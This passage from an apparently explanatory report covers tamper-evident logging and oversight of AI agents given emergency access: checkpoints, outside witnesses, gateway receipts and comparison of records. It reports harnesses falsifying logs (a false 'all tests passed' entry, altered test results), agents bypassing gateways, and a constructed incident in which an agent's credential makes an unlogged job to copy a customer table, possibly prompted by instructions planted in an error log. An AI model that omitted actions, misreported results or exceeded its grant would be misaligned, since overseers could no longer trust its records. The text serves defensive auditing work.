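| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

An agent that makes five calls a second all day would fill 4,320 batches of 100 calls. At the same prices, publishing them each day would cost about $10 on the cheaper network and nearly $30,000 on Ethereum.

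Readers have to know in advance which blockchain account belongs to the recorder, or an operator could point them to another one. If the blockchain is unavailable, the agent keeps working without new checkpoints. An operator can also delay publishing on purpose, so someone outside has to watch for late checkpoints.

Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Their recorder protects the actions it receives, but it cannot show that it received every action. Brömme describes a related problem. A compromised logging system could replace a harmful record with a harmless one before computing the fingerprint, and the blockchain would then preserve the fingerprint of the false record.

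For most emergency access, a blockchain is probably unnecessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves write that a hash chain with write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that parties who have already agreed on an auditor may find a timestamping authority or public log cheaper and simpler. A blockchain is more useful when two companies' agents work together, something goes wrong, and neither company trusts the other's records. The paper compares these options only by argument, because its experiments did not include timestamping or signed digests.

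| Place for the copy or checkpoint | Whom a reader must trust | Main cost | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account | The log account's administrators | Storage and extra administration | Deletion by those administrators |
| Object Lock in compliance mode | Amazon and whoever can close the account | Storage until the lock ends | Loss of entries before upload |
| CloudTrail digests | Amazon | Storage and regular checks | Deletion, though it becomes visible |
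| Co-signing witnesses | Enough of the witnesses | Finding and running them | Loss of the entries themselves |
| Public blockchain | The network's continued operation | Transaction fees | Loss of the entries themselves |

A sensible minimum is to keep a locked copy of the log in a separate account and send checkpoints to at least one outside party. The locked copy preserves the entries, and the checkpoints let someone who distrusts the organization verify them.

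### The checkpoint interval

An administrator can delete entries newer than the last outside checkpoint without leaving a trace. Suppose the log's operator sends out a checkpoint every hour, on the hour, and the night agent uses emergency access from 02:15 to 02:17. With an ordinary hash chain, the administrator can cut the log back to 02:13 any time before 03:00 and let it continue from there. The 03:00 checkpoint will then match the shortened log.

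If an override lasts *L* minutes, checkpoints are *I* minutes apart and the override starts at a random time, the chance that it falls entirely between two checkpoints is

max(0, 1 − *L*/*I*).

If a two-minute override starts at a random time, the chance that no checkpoint falls during it is about 97% with hourly checkpoints and 60% with one every five minutes. With one every minute, at least one checkpoint always falls during the override. But an intruder who knows the schedule can start just after a checkpoint and finish before the next one whenever the interval is longer than the override.

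CloudTrail's hourly digests are less exposed to this because CloudTrail hashes each log file on delivery. Deleting a file before the hour is up should therefore not keep it out of the digest.

Agent Flight Recorder has a different gap, because it closes each batch after a set number of actions. If the night agent makes 30 calls during its override and then stops, a batch of 100 stays unpublished until 70 more actions arrive, which could take hours on a quiet night. A logging system should close a batch when it reaches either a maximum age or a maximum number of entries.

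A shorter interval helps, but the best time for a checkpoint is when the issuer approves the emergency access. The issuer can release the credential in four steps:

1. It writes the grant to the log, including when the access will end.
2. The log's operator creates a checkpoint that covers the grant and sends it to an outside party.
3. The outside party confirms that it has the checkpoint.
4. The issuer gives the agent the credential.

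After this, nobody can hide that the agent received emergency access. An administrator can still delete the records of what the agent did afterward, so the operator should send more checkpoints during the access and another when it ends. Because the grant includes an end time, a reader knows when to expect the last checkpoint. Brömme similarly recommends anchoring events such as approvals, privilege changes and policy exceptions immediately, and routine messages in periodic batches.

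The confirmation in step 3 can delay a repair. A witness can usually confirm an entry in well under a second, but a blockchain may take much longer to finalize one. The organization can send the entry to several outside parties at once and continue when any one of them confirms it. If none does, the organization must either wait or grant access without confirmation.

The log also needs entries when nothing is happening, so that a truncated log doesn't look like the log of an idle agent. The logging system can write a numbered "still running" entry every 30 seconds and send a checkpoint with it to an outside party, which can raise an alarm if the next one doesn't arrive on time. If the agent makes five calls a second, the administrator could delete the records of at most about 150 of its latest calls unnoticed, plus any made while the checkpoint was on its way.

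This produces 2,880 checkpoints a day. At the prices Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed, publishing all of them would cost about $6.60 a day on the cheaper network and almost $20,000 a day on Ethereum. A witness could accept them without transaction fees. Publishing only the emergency grants on Ethereum would cost about $7 per grant, which is affordable if emergencies are rare.

A "still running" entry may be missing because of tampering or because the network failed. When the connection returns, the operator should supply the missing entries and a consistency proof. Even then, the reviewer should treat the gap as a period in which someone could have changed the log. "Still running" entries show only that the logging system is running, so an intruder who controls that system could keep sending them while leaving out the agent's actions.

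An altered log will go unnoticed unless someone checks it against the checkpoints. Brömme proposes a program that periodically compares the stored records with their published fingerprints and anchors its own reports. If the checks stop, the gap in the reports shows when they stopped.

### The end of Amazon's ledger database

An organization can also lose a protected log because its supplier closes the service. He and Yu's 2026 paper on the Distributed Trust Framework, a system for granting agents access through several approvers, names Amazon QLDB as the evidence ledger. QLDB, a database designed to reveal tampering with its history, shut down completely on July 31, 2025, according to AWS's *Services in Full Shutdown*. The prototype may have run before then, but nobody can build it today as described.

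Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, noticed that Amazon had announced the end of QLDB, launched in 2019, in its release history on July 18, 2024, without a more prominent notice. Customers had about a year to move. AWS says 12 months is the typical period between such a decision and the end of a service, but many organizations have to keep their records for longer than that.

Moving the data did not necessarily keep it protected. According to Vanhove (2024), in *Moving from Amazon Quantum Ledger Database (QLDB) to ledger in Azure SQL*, Amazon suggested its Aurora PostgreSQL database, which can keep detailed audit logs but does not let a reader verify them cryptographically. Vanhove works for Microsoft and was promoting a competing product. Still, if an organization copies its entries into an ordinary database, an administrator can alter them undetected, during the move or afterward,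 unless someone still has the old checkpoints and can check the entries against them.

An organization should be able to verify its log without the supplier's software. It can keep the entries in a documented format, store a copy with a second supplier, and give outside parties the checkpoints and the public keys to check them. It should verify the log before moving it, then check the new copy against the same checkpoints. It should also practice moving the log before a supplier forces it to, because a move can lose records by accident. In a constructed example from *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a company loses an hour of its authorization log during a storage migration, and an auditor can no longer determine whether anyone had approved one of the agent's emails.

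### Legal duties to keep and erase records

For decades, Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required securities brokers to keep any electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since amendments in 2022, brokers may instead use a system that records every change and deletion and can re-create the original. Under this option, the record of changes is as important as the original, so administrators must not be able to edit either. According to AWS, the consulting firm Cohasset Associates has assessed Object Lock for use under the rule. The rule is a useful precedent because brokers, like companies that run agents, keep records that may later become evidence against them.

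The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to Zhao, this duty starts on December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and education, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027, respectively. Companies that provide or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

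An agent that restarts a retailer's database probably isn't a high-risk system, but one that acts as a safety component in a power network may be. Even where the logging duty applies, it may not protect against silent deletion. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that the Act's logging article doesn't require cryptographic protection. Zhao adds that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, such as that a person approved every action.

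Some organizations also need to retrieve their logs quickly. According to Brömme, the EU's NIS2 directive requires essential and important organizations to give an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A locked copy that takes several days to retrieve would come too late for either.

Duties to keep records can conflict with duties to erase them. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organizations may keep personal data only as long as they need it, and people can often demand its erasure. Exceptions cover data that another law requires the organization to keep or that it needs for legal claims. If a hospital locks a log in compliance mode for ten years and its reason for keeping a patient's data in that log ends after two, nobody at the hospital can delete the log until the ten years are up. Governance mode would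 let an administrator with special permission delete it, but the same permission would let them remove evidence.

If the hospital encrypts the sensitive content and stores the keys elsewhere, it can lock the whole log in compliance mode and still erase a patient's data by destroying the key to it. The fields that stay readable may identify someone, such as the engineer who approved the access, so the hospital needs a reason to keep them. It should publish only fingerprints of whole batches of log entries on a public blockchain, because it can't erase anything there.

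Whoever controls the encryption keys can make evidence unreadable in every copy, including the locked ones, by destroying the keys. The hospital should apply NIST's two-person rule to destroying a key and record each destruction in the log. Neither person should be able to use or approve emergency access.

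## How to prevent emergency use that is never recorded

Locked copies and outside checkpoints protect log entries only after they are written. If the night agent copies a customer table and no program records it, the log still has no gap, its hash chain is valid and it matches every checkpoint. The log has integrity, meaning that nobody has changed or removed its entries, but it lacks completeness, which requires an entry for every relevant event.

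Financial auditors check entries in a company's books against evidence that the events happened. They also start from outside evidence, such as a customer's confirmation of a payment, and look for the matching entry. Zhao points out that an agent's log has no such outside evidence by default, because nothing else records each action.

### What a log with one writer can prove

Suppose the night agent restarts a database under a valid grant and logs the restart. If it also copies the customer table without a grant and doesn't log the copy, the log is the same as if it had only restarted the database. A reviewer who has only the log therefore can't tell whether every action had a grant.

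Zhao turns this into a proof. A rule for checking the claim can return "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". It is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false. Let *R*(*w*) be the records that the rule reads in history *w*, and let *V* be the verdict it computes from them. For two histories with

*R*(*w*₁) = *R*(*w*₂),

the verdicts *V*(*R*(*w*₁)) and *V*(*R*(*w*₂)) must also be equal. If the claim is true in *w*₁ and false in *w*₂, "supported" would be wrong in *w*₂ and "contradicted" would be wrong in *w*₁. A sound rule therefore has to return "undecidable" in both.

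Records written only by the agent and the team that runs it cannot prove that the agent took no unauthorized actions, because the records could look the same if it had taken one and left it out of the log. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints do not solve this, because an action that was never logged does not affect them.

Refuting the claim is much easier, because the reviewer needs only one authenticated action and a complete grant log with no grant covering it. In a constructed example from Zhao, a company claims that a person approves every external email with an attachment. The mail gateway shows that the agent sent one such email in March. The agent's chat interface recorded a user's confirmation, but the server that issues grants has no grant for that email. This refutes the claim for the whole month, even if other records are missing. But if the server's log had a gap,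 the missing grant would not refute the claim.

An agent's note that an engineer agreed to an emergency restart is weaker evidence of approval than a grant, because the agent or its software wrote the note. If the policy requires a person to approve the details of an action, the grant has to name those details, because a grant for "a restart" does not show that anyone agreed to restart the payments database.

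The proof assumes that the agent's side may omit actions but never invents them, and that the independent records are accurate. It does not show how often agents' logs are incomplete.

### Falsified and incomplete records in practice

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent harnesses and frameworks. A harness is the software that runs an agent, passes messages between the model and its tools, and usually writes the log. None of the sixteen kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept their own append-only log, and the other thirteen had no such log. A language model examined them by reading the source code, and a model from another company also found no exceptions, but no person rechecked this particular finding.

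In the experiments, five of these harnesses ran fourteen programming tasks twice each, for 140 runs in total. Dai and colleagues kept a separate record, which they call a ledger, outside the harness. It contained all messages between the harness and the model, the programs that the harness started and the files it changed. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's own record, treating items found only in the ledger as omissions and items found only in the harness's record as inventions or alterations.

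One test made a harness, aider, falsify its record while it was running. In 14 runs aider left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a false statement that all the software tests had passed. Aider's own hash chain was valid in all 28 runs, so it revealed none of the falsehoods. Comparing the record with the ledger revealed all 28. Zhao cites these results, and the current version of *Hearsay* supports them. The test covered only one harness and two kinds of falsehood, both planted by the researchers.

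The other tests altered one item in a copy of a finished record. They are closer to an auditor's work, because the program received each record by itself, with no unaltered copy to compare it with.

| Test | Falsehoods found | Honest records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| aider's own hash chain | 0 of 28 | Not applicable |
| Ledger, aider falsifying its record | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Ledger, new records from five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
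| Ledger, three harnesses, rules fixed before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Ledger, two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The single false alarm among the 115 new records understates the false alarm rate, because the researchers wrote some of the exceptions for harmless differences after seeing those records. With only the exceptions chosen beforehand, the program flagged 37 records, so the tests with fixed rules are better evidence. For the last row, the researchers corrected how their scoring program read one file format. Without the correction, it would have counted 47 of the 56 falsehoods.

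People and language models were much worse at detecting alterations when they had only the harness's record. The most cautious model flagged 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the honest ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the honest ones. A majority of three human readers flagged 37% and 10%, respectively. The models could usually identify the fault the agent had been working on, so a record can be informative without revealing that it was altered.

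Harnesses also lose information when nobody interferes. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model requests several at once, SWE-agent refuses them all and leaves both the request and the refusal out of the saved record. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records were incomplete, and 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing. Most were requests of this kind or calls with an argument that SWE-agent did not accept. SWE-agent had refused these missing calls, so their absence did not conceal any change to a system. But after an emergency, a reviewer would want to know that an agent had tried to delete a database, even if the harness stopped it.

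The study covers coding tasks of at most seven minutes, all run on one research team's machines. It shows that a separate record can expose omissions that a hash chain cannot, but not how often agents with emergency access make such omissions.

### Who can keep the second record

A second writer is an independent component that records the same actions as the agent's own log. Its value depends on where it is in the system and who controls it.

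*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes agent software that signs a receipt for each tool call with a key the language model cannot read. If the model claims to have searched a mailbox and no receipt exists, the software can detect the false claim. But the software that writes the receipts is too close to the agent. It also runs the tools, so a fault in it can affect both the tool calls and the receipts.

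A proxy between the agent and its tools is more independent. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) places one outside the agent's process and has it sign a receipt for every call. The receipt distinguishes calls the proxy refused from calls that ran and failed. This matters after an emergency because a failed restart may have stopped the database halfway, while a refused one never affected it.

The company that runs the agent usually runs the proxy or gateway too. That is good enough for catching an agent's omissions, but a customer who distrusts the company needs a record from someone else. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service receiving the agent's call should sign the receipt. The process, called Sello, has five steps:

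1. The agent's owner puts a public encryption key into the agent's access token, and the token's issuer signs it.
2. The service checks the token and carries out or refuses the call.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and fingerprints of the input and output.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's key, signs it and publishes it in a public log.
5. The owner finds the receipts that belong to the token, checks the signatures and decrypts them.

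The company running the agent cannot forge these receipts without a service's signing key, and the public cannot read them. The receipts contain fingerprints instead of the data, so the owner needs another copy of a command to learn exactly what it was.

Figuera acknowledges several weaknesses. A service can collude with the company that runs the agent, and an agent that works without calling any service produces no receipts. Services also currently have little reason to adopt the system. For an emergency inside one company, the company's own database can fill the service's role by keeping a log that the agent's team cannot change.

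A model provider can sometimes supply an additional record of an agent's model calls. Dai and colleagues obtained the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched their ledger exactly. For two harnesses they tested later, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls. Such copies show the model's requests, but not what the database did in response.

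That difference mattered when the researchers had a harness give the model false results as well. The harness changed a failed software test into a passed one before the result reached either the model or the log, so the record of the model's messages contained the same false result. The test program's exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. A second writer for emergency access should therefore record what happened to the system, not only the conversation about it.

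### Comparing grants, actions and the agent's log

An organization with an issuer and a gateway already has two records besides the agent's own log. The issuer's record shows what someone approved, the gateway's shows which actions passed through it, and the agent's log shows what the agent reported. But if one administrator can change all three, they give little more protection than a single record.

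The agent's log and the gateway's log should be compared entry by entry, because two logs with the same number of entries can still describe different actions. The issuer should number every grant, and the gateway should number every request. Each record should include both numbers, the exact action and the details that determine its effect, such as the database's name. A program can then check that every action in either log also appears in the other.

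Each gateway action should match only one log entry. Otherwise, an agent could repeat a genuine entry about a backup to make it look as if it had made two. Dai and colleagues found a similar weakness in their own checks when they asked a model to add 100 false items that the checks would miss. The checks caught all 65 items written with new text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence. After they limited reuse, the checks caught all 50 attempts in a second round.

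The table shows what a reviewer can conclude about an action that requires a grant. The conclusions about missing grants hold only if the issuer's record is complete for the relevant period.

| Grant from the issuer | Action at the gateway | Entry in the agent's log | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The agent had permission and logged the action, if the details match |
| Yes | Yes | No | The action went through the gateway, and the agent's log is incomplete |
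| No | Yes | Yes | The agent acted without permission |
| No | Yes | No | Someone acted without permission, and the reviewer has to find out who |
| Yes | No | Yes | The entry is false, the request never arrived, or the action bypassed the gateway |
| No | No | Yes | The same three explanations, but the agent also had no permission |
| Yes | No | No | The agent did not use the grant, or used it without leaving either record |

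A mismatch rarely reveals a motive, because an entry may be missing after a software crash, log tampering, or another program's use of the same credential. In Zhao's example, the mail gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, while the agent's signed log contains three. A person could also use that account, so the gateway's record doesn't prove that the agent sent the extra one. Giving each agent its own credential, tied to a secret key, would narrow the possible explanations.

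Records are also easier to use if they are linked from the start. In He and Yu's synthetic test, auditors using a single linked record could reconstruct why the system had allowed or refused 9,991 of 10,000 requests, compared with 2,300 under standing permissions and ordinary audit logs. The nine failures occurred because the researchers had deliberately removed outside receipts.

A second record takes extra storage. Dai and colleagues needed a ledger 1.08 times the size of the records it checked, and their implementation stored 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at each step. A second record can also duplicate personal data, so Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed for the comparison.

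### Actions that bypass the gateway

If an action bypasses the gateway and the agent doesn't log it, the records can be consistent but incomplete. The agent might bypass the gateway with a copy of a credential that the database accepts directly. It might already have a command line open on the database's machine, where it can restart the database without a new login. It might also ask another service to make the change using that service's own access.

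The organization should make the database refuse any change that does not come through the gateway, and block network connections between the agent and the database. In the test with three harnesses, Dai and colleagues confined each run so that it could reach the outside only through their logging proxy. None of the 84 runs connected by another route. These measures protect against the routes the organization knows about, but a later change to the network may open another.

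A database usually keeps its own list of changes, so the reviewer can also check that each change made during the emergency matches an action recorded at the gateway. A new account or altered permission with no matching action is strong evidence of a bypass. This check works less well for reads, because copying a table doesn't change it. The database would need to log reads too, at least for sensitive tables while an emergency grant is active.

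A team can test the arrangement with a drill in which someone tries to restart a test database without using the gateway. The team checks whether the database rejects the attempt and whether anyone receives an alert. A successful drill shows that one route is closed. Zhao concludes that even matching records cannot rule out an action that bypassed every recorded path.

### Recording a grant before issuing the credential

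An issuer that stores the grant and waits for confirmation before releasing an emergency credential follows the same order as write-ahead logging, which databases have long used to survive crashes. *LogAct* (2026) explains that the database writes a description of a change to its log before making the change. If the issuer creates the credential first and crashes before recording the grant, the agent has access that nobody can find in the record. If it stores the grant first and then crashes, the record contains a grant that the agent never received, which may confuse a reviewer but gives nobody access.

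The issuer can add a second log entry when it delivers the credential, so that a reviewer can tell whether a grant reached the agent.

For each action, the gateway can save a record of what it is about to do, wait for acknowledgment that the record was saved, forward the command and then save the result. If the result is missing, the reviewer knows that the action may have taken place and can check the database. If each acknowledgment takes 20 milliseconds, an agent making five calls a second would spend a tenth of each second waiting, which is acceptable for most repairs.

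Write-ahead logging works better for databases than for agents. A database can determine exactly which data a change will affect and can usually undo the change. *LogAct* notes that an agent, by contrast, may run arbitrary code. A script's text may not reveal everything the script will do, so narrow commands, like those at Google, are easier to record properly.

He and Yu treat missing evidence as a failure of authorization, not merely a gap in monitoring. Their framework also records requests that it refuses. The procedure in their paper stores the complete record only after the change, but their prototype makes about four separate entries per request: the justification, the approvals, the credential or refusal, and the outcome. A crash would therefore probably leave the earlier entries intact.

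*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes tying the record more closely to the credential. A separate program, the authenticator, holds the agent's keys in secure hardware, so the agent must have the authenticator sign its request to log in to a service. The authenticator checks whether a person has approved that type of action, then signs or refuses. It writes a record at the same moment, so the agent can't get a signature first and leave the logging for later. The record identifies the agent, the person whose authority it used, the action, its target and the decision.

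The records form a hash chain, and each signed request carries the latest hash to the service. The services then hold evidence about the record that the authenticator's administrator cannot easily remove. Each request also carries a number that increases with every request. If a service receives a number that is not higher than the last, someone may have copied the key, so the service revokes the credential. It also revokes the credential if the record chain is broken.

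The design does not specify how this last rule would work. The checks that Ganesan lists for services include the increasing number but not the chain of records, so it is unclear who would detect a break or how quickly. Under the rule, a damaged disk that breaks the chain could also cut off an agent in the middle of an emergency repair. When the chain breaks, an issuer could refuse new work but still let the agent reverse what it has already done, provided that another component records those steps.

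Only actions that need the authenticator's signature pass through it. If the agent edits a local file, the agent's own software reports the edit, and Ganesan labels such entries separately because they are weaker evidence. An administrator can stop the authenticator, although a missing signed heartbeat would reveal the interruption. Ganesan has not yet built the full system, so there are no measurements of its speed or of how often it would revoke a legitimate agent's access.

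### When the log is down during the emergency

If the issuer must wait for the log to acknowledge a grant before creating a credential, a log failure blocks emergency access. A log that works 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year. If its failures were independent of other emergencies, they would affect one emergency in a thousand. In practice, the same network fault or full disk may take down both the database and the log, so the share could be higher.

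One option is to refuse emergency access when the system can't log it. If the system granted access anyway, an intruder who wanted to act unseen would have a reason to disable the log first. Refusal is also simple to test and leaves no unrecorded period for reviewers to dispute. An agent that can't get access can still call a person. Brucker and Petritsch's break-glass model refuses a request if the system cannot log the access.

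Refusing emergency access when the log is unavailable can cause serious harm. A doctor may need medical records immediately to treat an unconscious patient. An intruder who disables the log could also prevent every emergency repair, which makes the log an attractive target. If emergency access is refused, people under pressure may turn to a permanent administrator password, whose use may leave even less of a trace.

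If the log is unavailable, the gateway can instead store entries locally until the log returns. It should keep them where the agent cannot write. Numbering the entries does not by itself reveal whether some have been removed from the end, so the organization can fix the total in advance and account for every number, as a shop does with a book of numbered receipts.

Suppose the issuer gives the gateway ten signed, numbered permits while the log is working, and keeps a list of them. Each permit allows one action on one named database, and the database requires a new permit for each action. During an outage, the gateway writes a local entry for every permit it uses. When the log is working again, the gateway must report each of the ten permits as used or unused. If it can't account for permits 8 to 10, up to three actions may be unrecorded, and the reviewer can look for them in the database's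 own records. If the gateway's disk is destroyed, up to ten actions may be unrecorded.

These permits should allow less than a normal emergency grant. They should cover only reversible actions that the organization has listed in advance, which rules out reading customer records. They should also exclude creating accounts and changing permissions, which could give the agent access beyond the ten actions. A person should repair the log, because an agent that can repair it may also be able to alter it.

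When the log is unavailable, the better compromise for agents is to refuse emergency access by default and allow only a short list of reversible actions. This delays some legitimate repairs until a person is available, but it limits what an intruder gains by disabling the log. A hospital may reasonably choose differently for doctors, who can be held responsible and can record the patient's name, the time and the reason on paper.

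### A constructed incident

A retailer lets its night agent request emergency access to one database. The grant lets it read the error log, restart the database and create maintenance jobs. The gateway records each action, and the agent's harness keeps its own log with a hash chain and outside checkpoints. The agent has its own credential, which expires after two minutes.

| Time | Event | Where the record is |
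|---|---|---|
| 02:14:05 | An independent monitor reports that the database has stopped responding | Monitor |
| 02:14:20 | The log store acknowledges the grant | Issuer and log store |
| 02:14:21 | The issuer creates a credential that expires at 02:16:21 | Issuer |
| 02:14:30 | The agent reads the error log | Gateway and agent's log |
| 02:14:52 | The agent restarts the database | Gateway and agent's log |
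| 02:15:08 | The agent's credential creates a job to copy the customer table at 02:30 | Gateway |
| 02:15:25 | The monitor reports that the database is working again | Monitor |
| 02:15:40 | The engineer on call revokes the credential because the emergency is over | Issuer |
| 02:15:42 | The gateway stops accepting the credential, and the database blocks further work under the grant | Gateway and database |
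| 02:30:00 | The database refuses the copying job | Database |

The revocation takes effect 39 seconds before the credential would have expired, which prevents up to 195 further calls at five calls a second. Revocation alone would not have stopped the copying job, because the job runs under the database's own account. The database rejects the job because its barrier blocks late work from a closed grant.

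At 09:30 a reviewer compares the records and finds three actions in the gateway's record but only two in the agent's log. The agent's hash chain is valid and its checkpoints match, because the log never contained an entry for the job. If the reviewer had read only that log, the incident would have looked like a successful restart.

The missing entry shows that the agent's log doesn't record every emergency action. The grant allowed maintenance jobs but didn't name a table or a destination, so whether the copying job was authorized depends on the policy. If the policy requires a person to approve those details, the job violated it. If a person has to approve only the type of action, the job may have been within the rules, and the retailer should change them.

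The reviewer still has to find out who requested the job. The gateway identifies the credential, but another program on the agent's machine may have copied it. If the model provider's stored messages show that the model requested the job, the harness failed to log the request. The reviewer should then check the error log that the agent had read 38 seconds earlier, since an attacker could have planted instructions there. If the messages contain no such request, the harness or another program may have requested the job, and the reviewer should examine the machine more closely.

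The database's refusal shows that this job did not copy the table. The table could still have been copied another way, so the reviewer should also check the database's record of reads and look for other jobs, accounts and keys created that night.

The retailer could have found the problem sooner by running a program to compare the records one minute after the credential's original expiry time. The program would have detected the missing entry at 02:17:21, more than 12 minutes before the job was due, and could have alerted the engineer while she was still awake. She could then have deleted the job even if the database had no barrier.
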